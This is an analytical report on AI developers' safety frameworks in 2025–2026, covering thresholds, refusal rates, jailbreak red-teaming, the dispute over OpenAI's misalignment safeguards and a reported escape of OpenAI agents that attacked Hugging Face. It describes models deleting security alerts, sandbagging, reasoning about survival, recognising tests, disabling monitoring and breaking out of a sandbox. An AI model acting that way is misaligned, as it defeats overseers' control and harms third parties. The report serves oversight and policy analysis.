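Outsiders could not check whether Grok 4 met the limit, because xAI did not publish the model's answer rate on the restricted questions. The near-zero rates in the model card come from a much broader set of criminal requests. xAI published the MASK result, a dishonesty rate of 43% against a limit of 50%, and said that telling the model to be honest in its system prompt had lowered the rate. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic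 misalignment. The objection is largely right, since lying in answer to a question is a weak proxy for acting against the developer's control.

### xAI drops its numerical limits

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, replaced the August text. xAI wrote it to comply with a new California law on frontier AI and kept both numerical limits. In the next version, effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed them. It now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" for each category. It does not define the tiers or explain why it dropped the old limits.

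In the same text, xAI wrote that frontier models working as agents can already provide "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and conducting cyberattacks. It wrote about frontier models in general and did not mention Grok. A company with a capability threshold for cybersecurity would have had to say whether its own model had reached that threshold.

xAI's next two model cards refer to thresholds that readers cannot find. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, the company described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving a threshold. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, it wrote that the newer model scored below the framework's safety thresholds and that the framework defined them. The June version contains no such definition.

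In both cards, xAI also considered the wrong kind of attacker for judging a threshold like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Those thresholds concern people with only basic training, but xAI inferred from the scores that the models would give limited practical help to someone already trained.

Grok 4.5 was close to the leading models on at least one cybersecurity test. xAI reported that it scored 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Citing those companies' own reports, xAI listed 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A large gap in ability therefore probably doesn't explain xAI's silence on cybersecurity thresholds.

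xAI explained its approach to biology in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September. It said that it tests capability before release and checks that the safeguards are adequate, but that refusing legitimate work also does harm, for instance by slowing the detection of outbreaks. It considers that risk as serious as the risk of helping an attacker. This explains why xAI wants precise refusals, but not why it declares no capability thresholds.

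The post also shows how much refusal rates depend on the questions. LatchBio, an outside evaluator, gave Grok 4.6 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, and the model refused 59.2% of them. It was the only model tested that refused more than half of the disguised tasks and also completed more than half of the routine ones. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model refused 100% of xAI's own dangerous biology queries. The two results are compatible because LatchBio deliberately made its tasks harder to recognise, but only xAI's result would have met a limit of 1 in 20.

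### Meta rates Muse Spark "high risk"

Meta introduced its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta first describes catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. It then judges whether a model without safeguards could substantially contribute to any scenario. If deploying the model could contribute that much, the model is "high risk", and Meta may release it only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". A "critical" model also needs safeguards before further development.

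Meta's thresholds, unlike xAI's limits, are ones a model can cross by becoming more capable. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta also found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release a dangerous agent. Meta rated cybersecurity and loss of control risks as moderate or lower.

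Meta's finding makes it easier to question why other developers declared no crossing. The table compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test with what each developer declared. Meta ran the test on Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and xAI tested its own models, so small differences in scores mean little.

| Model | Virology score | What its developer declared |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 49.7% | High risk before safeguards |
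| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | No CBRN alert reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | "Sub-threshold" |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Below the framework's thresholds |

The developer that declared no crossing had the highest-scoring models on this test, so counting declarations would be a poor way to find the most capable models. But one test cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, and the companies define their thresholds differently.

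Meta's main published evidence for its biological and chemical safeguards is how often the assistant refuses dangerous requests. Meta reports a refusal rate of 98.0% on one biology set, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also monitors users for persistent misuse but withheld the details to avoid weakening the protection. The model was less robust when an automated attacker adapted over several messages. These attacks got it to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. External human red-teamers found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed "the majority" before launch, which implies that some remained.

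Meta had promised to publish a report "in a timely manner" with each release. The Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, 20 days after launch. An earlier version may have existed, because Meta's launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), presented the report as part of that day's announcement. Meta says that its safeguards were working before launch, and that the chemical and biological ones were already on when it tried early versions of the model on a small share of users.

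The same two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, were the key decision-makers on the risk ratings, and either can approve a deployment under the framework. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed: the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

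Meta thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks if well-resourced experts used it to develop a new biological weapon. It also left the full assessment of those risks for future deployments because it was offering the model only in its own products, without an API. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again reported a high-risk finding before safeguards, and Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

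### What a grade for a framework can show

One way to avoid the selection problem is to compare what developers promise, whether or not they have declared a crossing. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. They scored every company on every criterion, and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

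Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already promises. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

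Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in a company's text made it hard for outsiders to predict its decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. xAI's later reference to undefined risk tiers has the same effect.

The grades don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks. The study lists this as a limitation, along with subjective scoring and its focus on whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. A company may protect its models well under a vague framework or break a detailed one. Anthropic scored highest but had admitted to four shortfalls under its policy, which it could identify partly because the policy was specific. The grades also go out of date quickly. Meta and xAI both replaced their frameworks within seven months.

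California's law may make vague wording more attractive. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although, according to the study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would find it harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than that it broke a commitment to a specific number.

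## February to July 2026: OpenAI's first High cybersecurity rating and the disputed safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and runs commands on a computer. It was the first launch the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models rated High. A California law requiring developers to follow their own frameworks had taken effect only in January, so the accusation was also an early test of that law.

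### What the tests showed

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to reach that level soon.

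OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each skill with a test.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional-level hacking challenges | Equal to its predecessor | Equal to its successor |
| Working consistently, so that an attacker can scale up or avoid notice | CVE-Bench, 34 challenges on known flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% |
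| Carrying out a complete attack | Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's threshold score on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the hacking challenges follow scripted paths, and the simulated networks lack the defences of a hardened target. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this qualification when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Goldman, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, 2026).

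OpenAI explained this classification better than its biology ratings, showing which tests the model had passed and that every earlier model had failed at least one. But it did not publish the threshold scores, and the model may have passed only narrowly. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough, and OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench. If GPT-5.2-Codex failed that test, the threshold was between 87% and 90%, a difference of about one challenge.

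The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, although OpenAI counts a network as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found no comparable improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had solved all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex also did slightly worse than both older models on vulnerability research, and solved nothing in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so the comparison is rough, but the results still fit OpenAI's cautious wording better than Altman's.

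### Safeguards against misuse

A criminal and a program's owner may both ask a model to find a flaw in the program, and the right answer to both is often the same. OpenAI therefore relied less on blocking whole subjects than it had in biology. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system, and to help with ordinary security work. Access to help with work between these, such as complex exploitation, which OpenAI calls high-risk dual use, depends on who is asking.

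Anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's full cybersecurity abilities by default, subject to monitoring. People who often used it for high-risk work had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep those abilities. OpenAI could also send suspicious requests to a weaker model or suspend an account. On launch day, OpenAI offered the model to paying ChatGPT users but held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of it at scale.

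As with the biology safeguards, a fast classifier picks out relevant conversations, and a slower reasoning model then judges them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of dangerous requests and 88.8% of dangerous answers. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the detection of a real attacker.

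Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the reasoning monitor, using earlier Codex models. They found six that worked on every test prompt and 14 that worked on most. In a second exercise, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated", meaning it would release the model first and fix them later.

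OpenAI argued that the results showed how much effort an attacker would need. The average of roughly 230 hours per complete jailbreak supports that. But the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained forbidden answers to 78% of the prompts in a set OpenAI had supplied. That many retries might expose an attacker to account enforcement, which was OpenAI's main remaining defence. OpenAI also observed that skilled teams found jailbreaks faster and that less skilled ones reported none. Because OpenAI's threat model concerns persistent, well-organised attackers, the institute's ten hours are a better guide than the average.

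The misuse safeguards were therefore running before release, as the framework required, and OpenAI published a summary of its Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. But OpenAI had become more willing to launch with known vulnerabilities. One known jailbreak was unfixed when it released GPT-5, and six complete jailbreaks were unfixed when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

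OpenAI again published little about security. Its paragraph on protecting model weights refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product released seven months earlier, so the company probably reused old text. It did not state that GPT-5.3-Codex met the framework's High security standard.

### The clause on misalignment

The Midas Project's complaint concerned harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Cybersecurity skill is relevant to that risk because OpenAI controls its models with software. A model that can break into computers may also be able to leave its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) or switch off the systems that monitor it. In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that OpenAI's staff had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete the security alerts that were blocking its progress. The model had been instructed to attack,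 so this was evidence of ability, not misalignment.

OpenAI addresses the danger in several passages of version 2 of the framework, which still applied in February. The two sides disagreed about how these passages fit together.

| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of High in cybersecurity | Describes attack capabilities and does not mention autonomy | Midas Project |
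| Column on risks, same row | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | OpenAI |
| Column on safeguards, same row | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition | Midas Project |
| Separate table, row on long-range autonomy | A "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear |
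| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards suffice | Midas Project |

OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex should have the safeguards "associated" with High cybersecurity capability. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. Readers might think that every internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this condition explicit in a later version of the framework. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause the harm described in a High threat model.

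The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally and concluded that OpenAI had released the model without a required protection. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), the Midas Project's own account, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

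OpenAI's best argument rests on the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, then the misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping control, which OpenAI had described only in combination with long-range autonomy. A model without that autonomy would not pose the risk, so it would not need those safeguards. This is plausibly what OpenAI's staff had in mind when they wrote the table.

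Exempting models that lack autonomy is still the weaker reading of the cybersecurity row. The row sets a capability threshold and lists what OpenAI must do when a model reaches it. OpenAI put one condition on the misalignment safeguards, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and could have added autonomy as a second. The appendix is stronger evidence against the company, because it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" first among the claims that can show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. If a model without autonomy were exempt from the requirement, OpenAI would have no reason to make that claim in a safeguards case.

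The appendix also suggests that OpenAI could have met its obligation fairly easily, without building every protection on the list. It could have written a misalignment case for GPT-5.3-Codex that relied on the model's lack of autonomy, if OpenAI's evaluations supported that claim.

### Ruling out autonomy without a reliable test

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had to rely on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models work in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in these tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

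The two readings therefore differ on what OpenAI had to do when its tests were poor. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI owed a safeguards case, which it could not complete without better evidence or other protections. Under OpenAI's reading, it could conclude from weak evidence that it owed nothing. OpenAI also treated the two capabilities differently, assuming that the model was High in cybersecurity because its tests could not rule that out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because imperfect tests had not shown it.

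Other evidence in the card weakened the argument that the model was safe because it lacked the ability to cause harm. Apollo Research instructed the model to sabotage another AI model by secretly altering its training. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. It found low rates of covert deception, but the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its actions from a realistic monitor.

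Five months before the launch, OpenAI had begun to monitor the behavior of models its staff used, and the system had grown to cover all internal use of Codex through standard software. OpenAI conceded that, because the monitoring reviewed actions after they happened, it could not prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, well enough for "a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI did regard the monitoring results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

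That concession makes the timing test easy to apply. If the framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had not finished them. It did not argue that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale", which would have been difficult because it described its system for monitoring that use as "large-scale". OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the shortfall, since outsiders would otherwise have had much less information. But it announced its interpretation on the day of the release, so nobody outside the company could contest it beforehand, and it could have amended the framework first.

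### The 2025 biology ratings

The row on long-range autonomy covers High models in every tracked category. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and later models as High in biology since July 2025. If the row applied whenever a model was High in any category, OpenAI should have prepared misalignment safeguards reports for those models too. It published no separate misalignment case with ChatGPT agent.

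The rest of the table counts against this reading. Taken alone, the sentence in that row supports it, since its only stated condition is a High or Critical capability. But the table covers "Research Categories", capabilities that OpenAI was still studying, and lists a "potential response" to each. For models that undermine their safeguards, the response is to make the safeguards case robust to "the discovered capability". For models that can survive and copy themselves, it is to make the subject a tracked category. These responses make sense only after OpenAI has found the capability. By the same logic, a misalignment report becomes necessary once a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in some category.

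The biology row also supports the narrower interpretation, because it requires security controls and safeguards against misuse but not against misalignment. If every High model needed a misalignment report, OpenAI would have had little reason to single out cybersecurity. The row on long-range autonomy therefore probably didn't apply to the 2025 biology ratings, unless one of those models had long-range autonomy that OpenAI had not reported. The wording is ambiguous enough that a careful reader could disagree.

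This interpretation of the separate table doesn't justify OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity row, where OpenAI required the safeguards themselves at the High cybersecurity threshold. The narrower reading of the table even gives the row its own purpose, which is to require protection in the one field where a model's skill could help it defeat OpenAI's controls, before OpenAI has established that the model can act alone for long.

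### What SB 53 requires

Before 2026, a dispute like this would have affected only OpenAI's reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. Nolan describes a catastrophic risk under the law as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

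The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter a company then valued at $730 billion. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own framework could harm the company more than the fine, since it would contradict years of public assurances.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Its defence concerned what the framework meant, not whether OpenAI was bound by it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

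It would be harder to prove that OpenAI misled the public than that it failed to follow its framework. At the start of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which suggests that it had activated all of them. But it disclosed the limits of its internal monitoring later in the card, so a careful reader would not have been misled.

SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, and Gallagher reports that Anthropic used this freedom to promise less just before the law took effect. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) voluntary. OpenAI, by contrast, had listed specific safeguards in a table, so the Midas Project could accuse it of a specific breach.

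The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's open-ended approach, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but objects that the companies now write them. She also points out that no independent body can settle a disagreement about a framework before a model is released. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

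### July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated internal test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. The models were the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. No human had directed them to attack the company, and OpenAI initially said they were trying to steal the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November.

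The incident revived the February dispute. Four days later, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston recalled that OpenAI had justified the missing safeguards by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. He argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had that autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". Several experts also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, a question OpenAI addressed publicly in August.

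OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. It said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not say in the statement whether the misalignment safeguards existed.

Johnston's argument is strong because it works even under OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If the model could also conduct an attack for days without human direction, it met the second condition OpenAI had set out in February, and the framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment under either reading.

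OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a deployment. The framework doesn't define "large-scale internal deployment", and the phrase more naturally describes staff using a model in their daily work than an evaluation in a sandbox. But if the term excludes tests, the framework left a serious gap, because OpenAI often tests its models without the safeguards it puts on released versions. The framework's appendix on misaligned models lists sandboxing, limits on internet access and monitoring of agents as possible protections, and these would have been just as useful during the test.

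The incident shows the danger of waiting for proof of autonomy before finishing the safeguards. OpenAI had admitted in February that it could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, so it had no dependable way of knowing when its exemption would stop applying. The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because different models carried out the attack more than five months later. OpenAI may have been right that the earlier model could not have done so.

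In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. The state also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If that is correct, OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the agents or alert the company in time. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it would also invest in ways to "more quickly intervene on misaligned behavior". OpenAI had already described slow intervention as a weakness in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

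### What California did next

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, though the state did not act on the Midas Project's complaint. At the end of September, he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, and says the office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

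In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). By early October, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

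Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws as the grounds, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control. The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking its published promises, but the state's case does not depend on how a court reads one row of the framework.

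The choice of law may also reflect the available remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost the company far more than a penalty of $1 million per violation.

In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because the second claim concerns internal deployment, OpenAI could not answer it by arguing that testing differs from deployment.

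OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It pointed to its strengthened safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about the full range of incidents. California has not announced a finding on whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards.

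## 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as its models near further thresholds

On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version dropped the policy's central promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to show that its newest model was below a threshold for automating AI research. In November, the company announced that it had met a rewritten threshold in the same field.

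Models that can do AI research could speed up the development of their own successors. Anthropic added a threshold for this ability in October 2024 because it feared that AI might then advance faster than anyone could test it. It also saw reaching the threshold as an early warning that models could automate research in other fields.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth in AI capability that comes from more computing power and better algorithms. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate dangers from misalignment and explained how it had reduced them.

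On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated in its public log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The log gives no score that would have settled the question.

That finding is weaker than the one version 2.2 called for, because a model can be below a threshold without being sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections.

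This time Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report probably covers much of what an affirmative case would have contained, so Anthropic did most of what crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it.

### What version 3.0 replaced

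The table compares the two texts. In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the AI research threshold.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fully automating entry-level research; at a higher level, dramatically accelerating AI progress | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Weapons, lower threshold | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, for all CBRN weapons | The same kind of help, for chemical and biological weapons only |
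| Weapons, higher threshold | Substantial help to the CBRN programme of a moderately resourced state | Significant help to threat actors in making chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 at the lower weapons threshold; ASL-4, not yet written, expected at the higher one | ASL-3 or better at both; for AI research, a list of security, monitoring and testing projects |
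| Pledge to pause | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable | Delay for highly capable models only, in two competitive situations |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments |
| Reports | Capability and Safeguards Reports, with public summaries at deployment | A public Risk Report every three to six months on all released models and some internal ones |
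| Outside review | Expert input, and a review of procedure about once a year | The yearly review, plus a public review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions |

The new policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their protections before going ahead. The policy does not require a delay if the race is close and even one competitor cannot make that argument, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for.

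Version 2.2 treated the presence of a careless competitor as an exception that Anthropic had to justify. Version 3.0 reversed the default, and Anthropic may now proceed unless it has evidence that one of the two situations applies.

Some of the new duties are stricter. Anthropic must say when it believes a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rival models to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Under the old policy, Anthropic only had to inform them. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

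The Roadmap goals are voluntary but can be specific. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic compared the system only with bounties on its biological classifiers, so the published result is weaker evidence for the chemical half of the goal.

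### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which controls would then be enough. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

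Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training if a model reached a threshold and the company could not be certain the model was safe. It quotes a board member who wrote that Anthropic was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) calls the new framework nonbinding and notes that it appeared in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, but does not show that the dispute caused the change.

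In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, but considered its experiment in voluntary self-government over. In a second article on version 3.0, he wrote that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises, and called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the required approvals from senior leaders would still have some effect. He also cited a test from the analyst Peter Wildeford, who argued that self-governance would largely have failed if Anthropic did not meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it was in the lead.

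GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favourable, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That argument is a good defence if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge when it became hard to keep. Nobody can check whether it would have, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before publicly declaring that a model had crossed a threshold that would have forced it to either pause or break the pledge. The paper also said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

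### Did the rewrite remove a duty that was about to apply?

On the public record, AI R&D-4 was the threshold closest to being reached, and Anthropic dropped it two weeks after saying that it was hard to rule out. Anthropic no longer had to declare that a model could replace junior researchers, but its obligations changed little in practice. It was already writing sabotage reports, and version 3.0 of its policy created a separate threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". This threshold applies as soon as it is plausible that a widely used AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic then has to describe the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

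The general pledge mattered more. In November, eight and a half months after the rewrite, Anthropic said it had met a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. That threshold closely resembles the higher AI research level in version 2.2. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to show adequate safeguards before training or deploying further models, or invoke the exception for careless competitors. The rewrite therefore seems to have removed a duty that would have applied within the year.

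Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic foresaw this in February, because they do not know which unreleased models it had, how those models had scored or what its staff expected of the next generation. They also do not know when it began drafting the new policy. Anthropic dates the first version of its red-teaming goal to 19 February, and a complete rewrite of the policy must have taken longer than the few days that followed. Anthropic was therefore probably already preparing to drop AI R&D-4 when it published its finding on Opus 4.6, so the results for that model alone are unlikely to have prompted the rewrite.

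### CB-1 and CB-2

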